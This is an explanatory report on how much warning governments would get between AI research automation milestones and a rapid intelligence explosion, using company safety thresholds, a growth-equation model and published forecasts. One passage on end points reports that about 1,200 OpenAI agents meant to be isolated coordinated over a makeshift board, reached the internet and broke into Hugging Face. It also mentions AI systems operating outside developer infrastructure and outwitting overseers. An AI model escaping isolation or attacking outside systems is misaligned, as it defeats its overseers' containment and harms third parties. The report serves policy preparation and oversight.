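# Warning time between AI research automation milestones and rapid acceleration of AI capabilities

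## What is being timed: milestones, end points and warning time

AI research automation means AI systems doing some or all of the AI research and development (R&D) that people used to do. It ranges from a chatbot that drafts a few lines of code to a system that plans, runs and interprets experiments without human direction. At some point in that range, AI progress might accelerate sharply, because each better system helps build the next one. Warning time is the interval between an observable step in the automation and that acceleration. Its length determines whether a government that waits for the step can still do anything useful.

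### How AI helps to build AI

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work inside an AI company roughly into engineering and science. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, decide which experiments deserve scarce computing power and interpret odd results. AI has advanced furthest in the engineering. People still have the advantage in choosing what to investigate, a skill usually called research taste.

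That advantage seems to be shrinking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test of the company's Claude models on 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Each model was given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which was told how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the human had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked only moments at which the human had gone astray, the rise over five months is more informative than the scores themselves, which don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

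The idea that such a process could feed on itself goes back at least to 1964, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than any human would set off an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the modern version in two steps. AI systems that get better and faster at research enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The paper focuses on a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems greatly accelerate AI progress by improving AI software, without needing more chips. It focuses on software because a company can use an improved model in its own laboratory almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. If AI systems that match expert researchers cost about as much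 to run as today's systems, one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that companies employ now.

That workforce might not speed up progress in proportion to its size, because good ideas get harder to find and experiments use computing power that extra researchers do not supply. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop expected rapid progress to very advanced systems, while others expected an early plateau. They broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and warrants some preparation now.

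People want a warning sign largely because of this disagreement. Slowing AI research would delay medicines and reduce economic growth, with no benefit if no acceleration was coming. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP, a Washington think tank, examined their letter and proposed a conditional form of pacing, in which analysts set thresholds for particular kinds of automated research and resources move away from those activities only if a company exceeds them. IFP suggested that concrete thresholds might also help opposing camps agree on a policy. That seems right, since someone who thinks a threshold will never be reached gives up little by accepting it.

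A government can't wait until the acceleration is obvious. Toner and colleagues point out that because companies use new models internally before releasing them, an enormous acceleration could happen inside a company with few outward signs until its results appeared all at once. Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments have to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in.

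### One timeline, four intervals

A milestone is an observable level of AI research automation that might serve as a warning sign. It becomes a trigger once a government has decided in advance how it will respond. The end point is the event before which that response must be working, and the lead time runs from the milestone to the end point.

Not all of the lead time is available for use. Suppose that a company reaches a milestone on 1 January. It takes a while for anyone in the company to be sure of this, and longer for officials to have evidence they trust, which they get on 1 May. Those four months are the detection lag. The officials then invoke their powers, the company's lawyers object, somebody has to hire inspectors, and the measures take effect on 1 November. Those six months are the response lag. If the end point arrives on 1 July of the following year, the lead time was eighteen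 months, and the usable lead time follows by subtraction:

usable lead time = lead time − detection lag − response lag = 18 − 4 − 6 = 8 months

If the end point came earlier, on 1 September of the first year, the lead time would be eight months and the usable lead time would be minus two months. The government would be late even though it believed the warning and acted on it.

The response lag ends when a measure takes effect, which may be well after it is ordered. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments in August 2026. Over the following week, in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. The restriction presumably achieved OpenAI's aim, which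 was security, but a government that had ordered it to slow research down would have found that most of the research had moved to other models.

### Milestones, from early to late

The earliest candidate milestone, based on the share of code that AI writes, has already passed. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure is weak evidence of acceleration. Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, lists possible reasons: AI code may be more than twice as long as human code for the same function, and people may be producing a lot of low-stakes code, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much, that they wouldn't have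 written before. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had guessed for the same reason that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

It is better to measure whole tasks. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far Claude carries out the company's R&D. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group, that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works with no human intervention). At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. Chan and colleagues report that 1% of R&D work was at this level in March 2026 and 26% in August. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that in August more than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none had reached AL5.

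Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and documents of July 2026 and sorting them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate instance of Claude assigned the level. Because one model family graded its own share of the work, a government would want someone else to repeat the exercise before basing a law on it. Still, grading error could produce a rise from 1% to 26% only if it were very large and had grown between spring and summer.

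OpenAI's figures for the same summer support the same conclusion. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. But people still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

The next milestones have not been reached. Their most exact definitions come from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model by the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. It defines an Automated Coder as an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The test compares two versions of the company: one with its human coders but no coding AI, and one with the AI but no human coders. The AI may use up to 5% of the company's computing power, and it qualifies as an Automated Coder when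 the second version progresses as fast as the first. From then on, the company would rather lose its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AI that writes 80% of the code falls well short of this milestone, because people may still supply a part that the rest is useless without.

A Superhuman AI Researcher can do all AI research, which makes a company's human researchers unnecessary. It must qualify as an Automated Coder and match the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the company's best researcher, while using 1% of the company's computing power. Other authors use "full automation" of AI R&D to mean something close to this.

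The remaining milestone is a measured speedup multiple, which is the pace of AI progress divided by the pace before AI research automation mattered. It has no fixed place in the order, since a doubled pace might come before or after the Automated Coder, depending on how much a shortage of computing power slows research. The multiple measures what governments worry about, but nobody can observe it directly.

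Companies can ask their staff about uplift, which is how many times more productive AI makes people at a given kind of work. Uplift is always larger than the speedup in overall progress, because faster researchers still wait for experiments, but how much larger is disputed. In March 2026 the median answer among 130 of Anthropic's research staff was that Claude raised their output about fourfold, which the company took to be somewhat too high. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would need an uplift roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, putting the doubling at about a fivefold acceleration of labour and reading the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eightfold. METR's guess was around 3.5. These estimates measure slightly different quantities, but they differ too much for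 that to explain the spread. If the staff were right about their fourfold gain, the pace of progress had already doubled by March on METR's conversion but was far from doubling on Anthropic's. When a trigger written in terms of uplift should be set off would therefore depend on which conversion is right.

### The thresholds that companies have set themselves

Three leading developers have included milestones of this kind in their safety policies. Each policy binds only the company that wrote it, but a government looking for a trigger would probably start with these milestones.

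Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in version 3.3 of May 2026, sets its AI R&D threshold partly by the pace of progress. Version 3.0 referred to AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, and the two updates since then dealt with other matters. The distinction matters because of the dispute over uplift. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's approach, says AI would also meet the threshold if it could substitute for the company's whole set of research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

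Anthropic says it has not reached the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports on the company's August 2026 risk assessment, in which Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but, it believed, not yet twice as fast. In its documentation for the later model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged the model to be well below its human researchers and engineers. In February, the company had already acknowledged that confidently ruling out its earlier AI R&D threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. METR has also published an independent assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic as of October 2026.

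OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. It dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that it remains the foundation of the company's approach. A model reaches High when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten security. Critical means fully automated AI R&D, which either of two indicators can establish. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

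The lagging indicator would give poor warning. If "several months" means three, a company progressing at five times the 2024 rate would make fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before the indicator was met. The leading indicator comes earlier but is vague. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, objects that OpenAI has never given a criterion for "superhuman research-scientist". It also objects that self-improvement was the only tracked category for which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documentation listed no external evaluator.

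OpenAI has not yet reached the leading indicator by its own account, since its target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028 and people still set its research priorities. In September 2026, it announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That sounds much like the High level, but OpenAI did not link the two in the announcement. A Critical rating also does not necessarily prevent a model's release. OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra while rating it Critical for cybersecurity, so release depends heavily on whether the company judges its own safeguards to be good enough.

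Google DeepMind has separate thresholds for automating machine-learning research and for accelerating it. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026), the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached as of October 2026.

The thresholds in these policies include a doubled pace, a fivefold pace and full replacement of the research staff. Anthropic measures pace against a 2018 to 2024 baseline, while OpenAI uses 2024 alone. The statement "no company has crossed its threshold" therefore combines several different claims.

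### End points

The earliest proposed end point is self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues take the term from the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, who define it as the state in which AI systems can accelerate AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. A company in that state could freeze its staff and its stock of chips, and its progress would still get faster. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as a necessary condition for a software-driven explosion and think that recent systems are probably approaching it. It is an awkward target for policy because the pace of progress may look ordinary when it begins, even though that pace has started to increase.

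At ten times the pace, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks. Chan and colleagues measure from today's pace, while a speedup multiple is relative to the pace before automation mattered. If automation has already made progress one and a half times as fast, ten times today's pace is fifteen times the pace before automation mattered.

Other end points concern what AI can do, however fast it got there. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project makes this concrete by specifying that the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the present-day United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The project defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, again at virtually all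 cognitive tasks. Which kind of end point matters depends on the worry. Pace matters to someone who fears that institutions will fail to keep up, but a particular capability, such as outwitting the people who oversee the AI, could also arrive at a moderate pace, so someone who fears that should watch for the capability itself.

For a government, the end point that matters in practice is the last moment at which intervention still works, rather than a particular level of AI, and that moment depends on the intervention. Inspectors inside a company are useful while its staff understand the research well enough to answer questions, and Chan and colleagues expect that understanding to fade as people do less of the work. Shutting down a data centre works as long as the AI systems in it run nowhere else, which is not assured. In July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working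 in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might go on operating outside their developers' infrastructure. Some protections, such as new legal safeguards or stocks of medical countermeasures, can take years to build, so the last useful moment to start on them may come before any of the remaining milestones.

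### Why the warning has no length until both ends have names

Chan and colleagues admit that saying precisely what counts as an intelligence explosion is tricky, and leave it to future work. For a question about timing this is a serious gap, as an invented timeline makes clear. Count in months from the day AI writes 80% of a company's code, and suppose that the Automated Coder arrives in month 18, self-sustaining acceleration in month 27, the Superhuman AI Researcher in month 30, tenfold pace in month 47 and superintelligence in month 54. The lead times, in months, are then:

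| Milestone | to self-sustaining acceleration | to tenfold pace | to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 80% of code | 27 | 47 | 54 |
| Automated Coder | 9 | 29 | 36 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | −3 | 17 | 24 |

A single hypothetical future can give a warning time of four and a half years or a negative one, depending on the milestone and end point chosen. Negative values can occur with real dates too, because acceleration can start to sustain itself while people still do some of the research, and full automation then comes too late to warn of it. If detection and response take ten months, as in the earlier example, the Automated Coder also comes a month too late to warn of self-sustaining acceleration, but it still leaves nineteen months before tenfold pace.

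So two forecasters can agree on every date, yet one can tell a minister that there will be years of warning and the other that there will be none. The intervals in the table are illustrative, except for the 17 months from full automation to tenfold pace, which Chan and colleagues calculate from a simple model of the feedback loop. They assume that research will continue to yield as much as it has in the past and that nothing else slows progress.

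## Calculating the interval from a model of the feedback loop

The 17-month figure comes from an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 to describe how technology grows in a whole economy. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. Researchers often measure A by the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. If 2025 models need a third of the training compute that 2024 models needed to perform equally well, A has tripled. E is research labour, counted in human researchers or their AI equivalents. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and below 1 the gain is smaller because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas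 get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

(1/A) × dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed staff, the top of the fraction stays the same while the bottom grows, so progress slows down. AI companies have avoided this so far by hiring very fast.

Full automation makes E depend on A. Suppose that a software improvement halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher. The same chips can then run twice as many of them, so E is proportional to A. Alternatively, the improvement might make training more efficient, in which case the company gets smarter AI researchers instead of more of them. E is then proportional to A only if the gain in ability is worth a proportional increase in numbers, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. They make it anyway, and both cases lead to E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this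 into the growth rate gives:

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates. If they are equal, software improves at a constant exponential rate. If λ is smaller, each improvement adds too little research labour to make up for the greater difficulty of the next one, and progress slows. Chan and colleagues call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort, and acceleration requires r to be above 1.

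From here on, r means λ/β, but papers define it differently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a mathematical study from Oxford University, uses r for the whole exponent of A in the equation for dA/dt, which is 1 + λ − β. Both definitions put the threshold at 1. They also give the same value, 1.39, for the exponents Chan and colleagues use, but only because β is close to 1 there. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.4, r would be 1.5 as defined here and 1.2 as Ord defines it.

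### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

The exponents come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an article in Epoch AI's newsletter. Chan and colleagues average its central estimates across three fields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

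For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times, which Chan and colleagues round up to 9. They take the length of the first doubling from a recent estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. Adding up the nine doublings gives:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The first three doublings take ten and a half months in total, while the last three take two months. By the end of the third doubling, more than half of the time has passed, but the pace is only a little over twice what it was at the start.

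### The time between any two speedups

A government would want to know the time left from whatever pace it observes, which a sum of doublings doesn't conveniently give. The same equation yields a formula for it. Let m be the speedup multiple, g the growth rate of A when m is 1, and θ the difference λ − β. The growth rate at any moment is then m × g. Because m is proportional to A^θ, m itself grows θ times as fast as A does:

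dm/dt = θ × g × m²

It follows that 1/m falls by the same amount, θg, every month. The time for the multiple to rise from m₁ to m₂ is therefore:

t = (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / (θg)

A doubling time of 4.5 months gives g = ln 2/4.5 ≈ 0.154 per month, so θg is about 0.060. Going from twice the pace to ten times the pace takes (0.5 − 0.1)/0.060, or about 6.7 months. Going from three times to ten times takes about 3.9 months.

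From 1x to 10x the formula gives 15 months instead of 17. Nearly all of the difference comes from how the pace changes during a doubling. Chan and colleagues in effect hold it constant during each doubling and raise it in one step at the end, so the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months. In the continuous version the pace rises throughout, so the first doubling takes 3.9 months, and each later one is also about 12% shorter than in their sum. Rounding 8.5 doublings up to 9 makes very little difference, because the extra half-doubling comes when doublings take about two weeks. The continuous version follows the equation more closely, but two months is small compared with the other uncertainties.

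According to the formula, the interval depends far more on the starting point than on the end point. Moving the end point from 10x to 100x adds only a month and a half, while measuring from 2x instead of 1x removes more than eight months.

This makes it important that the model starts with full automation, since E is proportional to A from the first day, but at today's pace of progress. That pace is hard to reconcile with a jump from thousands of researchers to the equivalent of millions. Even if λ were only 0.3, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress eight times as fast. In reality AI takes over research gradually, so much of the speedup should come before full automation. If the pace has already tripled by then, the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone would precede tenfold pace by 3.9 months, less than half of the ten months that detection and response took in the earlier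 example.

The formula is less reliable if the pace doubles while people still do part of the research. The remaining human tasks slow progress, which weakens the feedback, but each task that AI takes over gives research an extra speedup that ends after full automation. Either effect could be larger, so 6.7 months might be too long or too short. Simulations with staged milestones are meant to model this transition.

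### How well anyone knows r

If software quality and research labour both grow steadily for some years, the growth equation requires λ times the growth rate of labour to equal β times the growth rate of software. Otherwise the growth of software would not stay steady. Rearranging gives:

r = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research labour

So r can be estimated from two trends, both hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill use the number of published papers in a field as a stand-in for research effort. For software quality they have only an average growth rate for each field, so they have to assume that progress was constant. Their central estimates of r lie between about 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models), and only the last lies wholly above 1.

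They also try a different measure of research effort, which combines the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025, with two thirds of the weight on computing. By this measure, research inputs grew at a continuous rate of about 1.15 a year, while software grew at about 1.1, so r is about 0.96. This change of measure alone moves the estimate for language models from well above the threshold to just below it.

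Some of the errors have a known direction. Ho and Whitfill point out that their measures miss research done elsewhere. For example, language models rely on residual connections, an idea that owes a lot to computer vision, and OpenAI's work often draws on academic research. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort inside the companies, so including it would raise r. Chan and colleagues identify a bias that makes estimates of r too high. The data come from years in which training compute was growing quickly, and some software improvements, such as the transformer architecture, bring large gains only at large scale. Those gains count as software progress in estimates of r, although they might not have appeared with a fixed stock of chips.

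A more recent estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), puts r at 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The paper measures software quality mainly by how cheaply a model runs, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. Four measurements of efficiency growth range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year, and Tadepalli's weighted average is 2.5-fold. Staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Converted to continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for staff, and r is the first divided by the second.

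Tadepalli also doubts that cheaper AI researchers would be enough. In the standard model, enough first-year students can replace the best researcher in the field, which seems implausible. Tadepalli therefore also requires the share of research tasks AI can do to grow fast enough, and finds that it probably does. Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations of the inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the input ranges were chosen to span the published evidence. The conditions also concern the long run, so they don't give a date for an explosion.

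For the length of the interval, r is not enough. The formula depends on the difference λ − β, which for a given r is proportional to λ:

θ = λ × (1 − 1/r)

The value of 1.40 for λ is hard to believe. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as though researchers never duplicated each other's work and each became more productive as their number grew. Ord and Tadepalli both restrict λ to 1 or less. Ho and Whitfill themselves call an exponent above 1 unrealistic. They say that limited data prevent a good estimate of either exponent alone, although they hope that the ratio is reasonably sound. If r stays at 1.39, reducing λ to 1 lengthens the time between 1x and 10x from 15 months to 21, and reducing it to 0.5 lengthens the time to 42 months.

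The table shows the interval recalculated for several values of r, with the initial doubling time kept at 4.5 months. The last column shows how much better the software would have to become before the pace was ten times as fast.

| r | 1x to 10x, λ = 1.40 | 1x to 10x, λ = 1 | 2x to 10x, λ = 1 | Improvement in A from 1x to 10x, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.89 (language models, Ho and Whitfill) | 9 months | 12 months | 5.5 months | 130-fold |
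| 1.39 (average used by Chan and colleagues) | 15 months | 21 months | 9 months | 3,900-fold |
| 1.26 (computer vision, Ho and Whitfill) | 20 months | 28 months | 13 months | 70,000-fold |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli) | 5.3 years | 7.4 years | 3.3 years | 2,000-trillion-fold |

When r is only slightly above 1, progress accelerates but would probably never reach a tenfold pace. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, and it would presumably do so long before software had improved by a factor of 2,000 trillion. The practical threshold for an explosion is therefore somewhat higher than 1. How much higher depends on how much room for improvement is left, which nobody knows.

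Below 1, θ is negative and 1/m rises, so the formula describes a slowdown. Tadepalli compares published estimates, including one of 0.83 from computer chess. With that value and λ = 1, the pace falls by half in 32 months. The arrival of millions of AI researchers could still cause a large speedup, but it would fade.

The table has a weakness of its own: it varies r while keeping the initial pace fixed, although r is calculated partly from the pace. If h is the growth rate of research labour, then r = g/h, and the denominator of the lead-time formula becomes:

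θg = λ × (g − h)

So the interval depends on how much faster software grows than the research staff. With λ = 1 and Tadepalli's figure of 0.86 a year for h, the time from 1x to 10x is 15 years if software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, because the two rates are nearly equal. It falls to under four years if efficiency grows threefold a year, which is roughly what Ho and Whitfill assume for language models, and to 11 months if efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or more than sixfold a year.

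Chan and colleagues combine that fast doubling time with exponents that probably reflect slower progress. If software does improve sixfold a year, r is likely to be higher than 1.39, which would make the interval shorter than they calculate. A more realistic λ would lengthen it. These corrections could roughly cancel, in which case 17 months would be about right, though partly by luck. Better data on efficiency would help most. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

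None of these figures accounts for a shortage of computing power or data, which the equation leaves out. This omission could change the conclusion. To adjust roughly for experimental compute, Ho and Whitfill divide their estimates of r by three, which puts all of them below 1. The company data in Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, support opposite conclusions depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

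### The time it takes to go round the loop

In the equation, every improvement also speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time for one trip round this loop the generation time, and it varies with the kind of improvement. An AI agent might redesign its own scaffold (the software through which a model uses tools) in seconds, better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's chip-printing machines would take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

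If generation time is ignored, the model predicts infinite software quality less than two months after reaching tenfold pace. When each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or 18.75 months. Modellers don't expect this, and treat it as a sign that the equation stops applying at some earlier point. Ord points out that a curve can head towards such a vertical asymptote only if generation times shrink towards zero, quickly enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. If the loop can never take less than a day, or even a second, only a finite number of trips around it fit in before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so quality stays finite however large the gains.

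Growth can still be faster than exponential without an asymptote. For example, if each pass through a loop of fixed duration adds A² to A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Economists' models tend to obscure this possibility because they make dA/dt proportional to a power of A, and any faster-than-exponential growth of that form has an asymptote. Ord thinks growth without an asymptote is the more likely kind, since generation times almost certainly have a minimum.

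The effect on the last months of the interval depends on the kind of end point. Suppose that each trip round the loop doubles A, so that the doublings in the 17-month calculation are also generations, and that no generation can take less than a month. The first six doublings still take about 15 months. The seventh would have taken 26 days but now takes a month, as does every one after it. The pace levels off at four and a half times its initial value, so it never reaches the tenfold end point.

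An end point defined by capability would still arrive, but later. The floor would delay an end point nine doublings away by about a month, from month 17 to month 18, and one fifteen doublings away by about six months, from month 18 to month 24. A floor of one week would not delay the first nine doublings or tenfold pace.

The realistic minimum length of the loop is unclear. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can now take three months or more. If every doubling needed a new run of that length, the pace could never rise above one and a half times its initial value. But companies can improve an existing model repeatedly after its main training, more efficient training would shorten the runs, and a single run can include several improvements. If the gain per generation kept growing, the pace could keep rising even with a floor. Ord considers a constant proportional gain quite plausible,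 though. In his sketch of that case, growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. It becomes faster than exponential while automation shortens the loop, then settles into a much steeper exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and levels off as software approaches its limits.

On that path, the warning signs would be strongest in the middle phase, when growth rates are rising, but they wouldn't show how far the rise will go. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months. Growth that kept rising in this way would look explosive but never reach an asymptote. Measurements over a limited period can't show whether a curve will reach one without strong assumptions about its shape. Ord therefore suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the subsequent reinforcement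 learning. A government with those figures could at least see whether the loop was still getting shorter. Ord adds that even a steady tenfold speedup, with no change in the shape of the curve, could be dangerous.

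## Published forecasts of the interval and how far they disagree

The growth equation starts on the day AI takes over all the research, so it can't give a lead time from an earlier milestone, such as the automation of coding. Several forecasters have also modelled the earlier period. Their central estimates of the time from automated coding to superintelligence range from about one year to more than three. They also allow for outcomes far outside that range, and the best-known forecasts have been revised repeatedly.

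### From superhuman coder to superintelligence in about a year

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told the story of an imaginary AI company that automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence before the year is out. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, set out the calculation behind it. ("Takeoff" is forecasters' usual word for the climb from automated research to superintelligence.)

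The calculation starts from a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. To reach it, an AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has researchers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute doesn't grow afterwards.

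The forecast divides the rise in AI capabilities into three steps. For each step, it gives estimates of how long people would need without help from AI, and of how many times faster AI makes software progress at the start and end of the step. People alone would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher. That work would take almost ten months at the fivefold pace expected from a superhuman coder, and two months at the 25-fold pace expected from a Superhuman AI Researcher. Because the pace rises during the step, the simulation gives a time between the two, about four months.

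| Milestone | Median date | 80% interval | Speedup of software progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | | 5x | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | 25x | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (vastly better than any human, at AI research) | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | 250x | 95 years |
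| Superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | 2,000x | |

Most of these inputs are judgements. For the fivefold pace, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding becomes about a hundred times as fast, then allow for the parts of research that a coder doesn't speed up much, such as waiting for experiments and discussing the results. The four-year estimate combines several cases. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a Superhuman AI Researcher, so the step takes no time, and a 25% chance that it lacks only skills that people could teach it in about two years with new training exercises. In the remaining 60%, the step needs either much more training compute or a scientific advance, and would take people about five years.

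There is even less evidence for estimating the later steps. The 80% interval for how long people would need for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The median forecast is that superintelligence follows the superhuman coder by thirteen months, but this interval is so wide that superintelligence might follow within three months or not arrive this century. Kokotajlo and Lifland also consulted four forecasters at FutureSearch, who estimated six or seven months for the first step alone, nearly twice as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland did.

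### How much progress fits into the first year

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, ask how many years' worth of AI progress would fit into the year after full automation. A year's worth of progress means the recent yearly gain from software and computing power combined. Three such years separate GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. They start from the point where a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast.

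The model adds experiment compute to the growth equation as a separate input and holds it constant. The result then depends mainly on how much the pace of progress jumps at full automation, the returns to research effort after that, and how far software can improve before it reaches fundamental limits.

Progress speeds up by much less than the 900-fold increase in labour, because all the new researchers share the same chips. In one survey, five AI researchers guessed that overall progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast. Most of the methods that Davidson and Houlden tried gave a 10-fold to 28-fold speedup in software progress. They chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easiest improvements by then.

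They estimate r, the returns to research effort, by adjusting a measurement of 1.4 from computer vision. They double it because better training makes AI researchers smarter as well as cheaper, and raise it to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. They then cut it to 3 because experiment compute stops growing, to 1.7 because some past gains came from working with ever larger systems, and to 1.2 because ideas will have become harder to find by the time full automation arrives. Each adjustment is defensible, but leaving out the last one or two would have produced a very different forecast. The range they use for r, 0.4 to 3.6, covers everything from an acceleration that quickly dies out to an extremely rapid one.

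They estimate the limits of software progress by comparing AI training with human learning. They suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning, and they argue that human learning is far from optimal. Software could therefore become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. In the model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

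Davidson and Houlden then ran many simulations of the year after full automation, drawing the parameters at random from these ranges. In 57% of the simulations, more than three years of progress fitted into one year or less, and in 18% more than ten years did. They round these figures to 60% and 20% and warn against trusting more than one significant figure.

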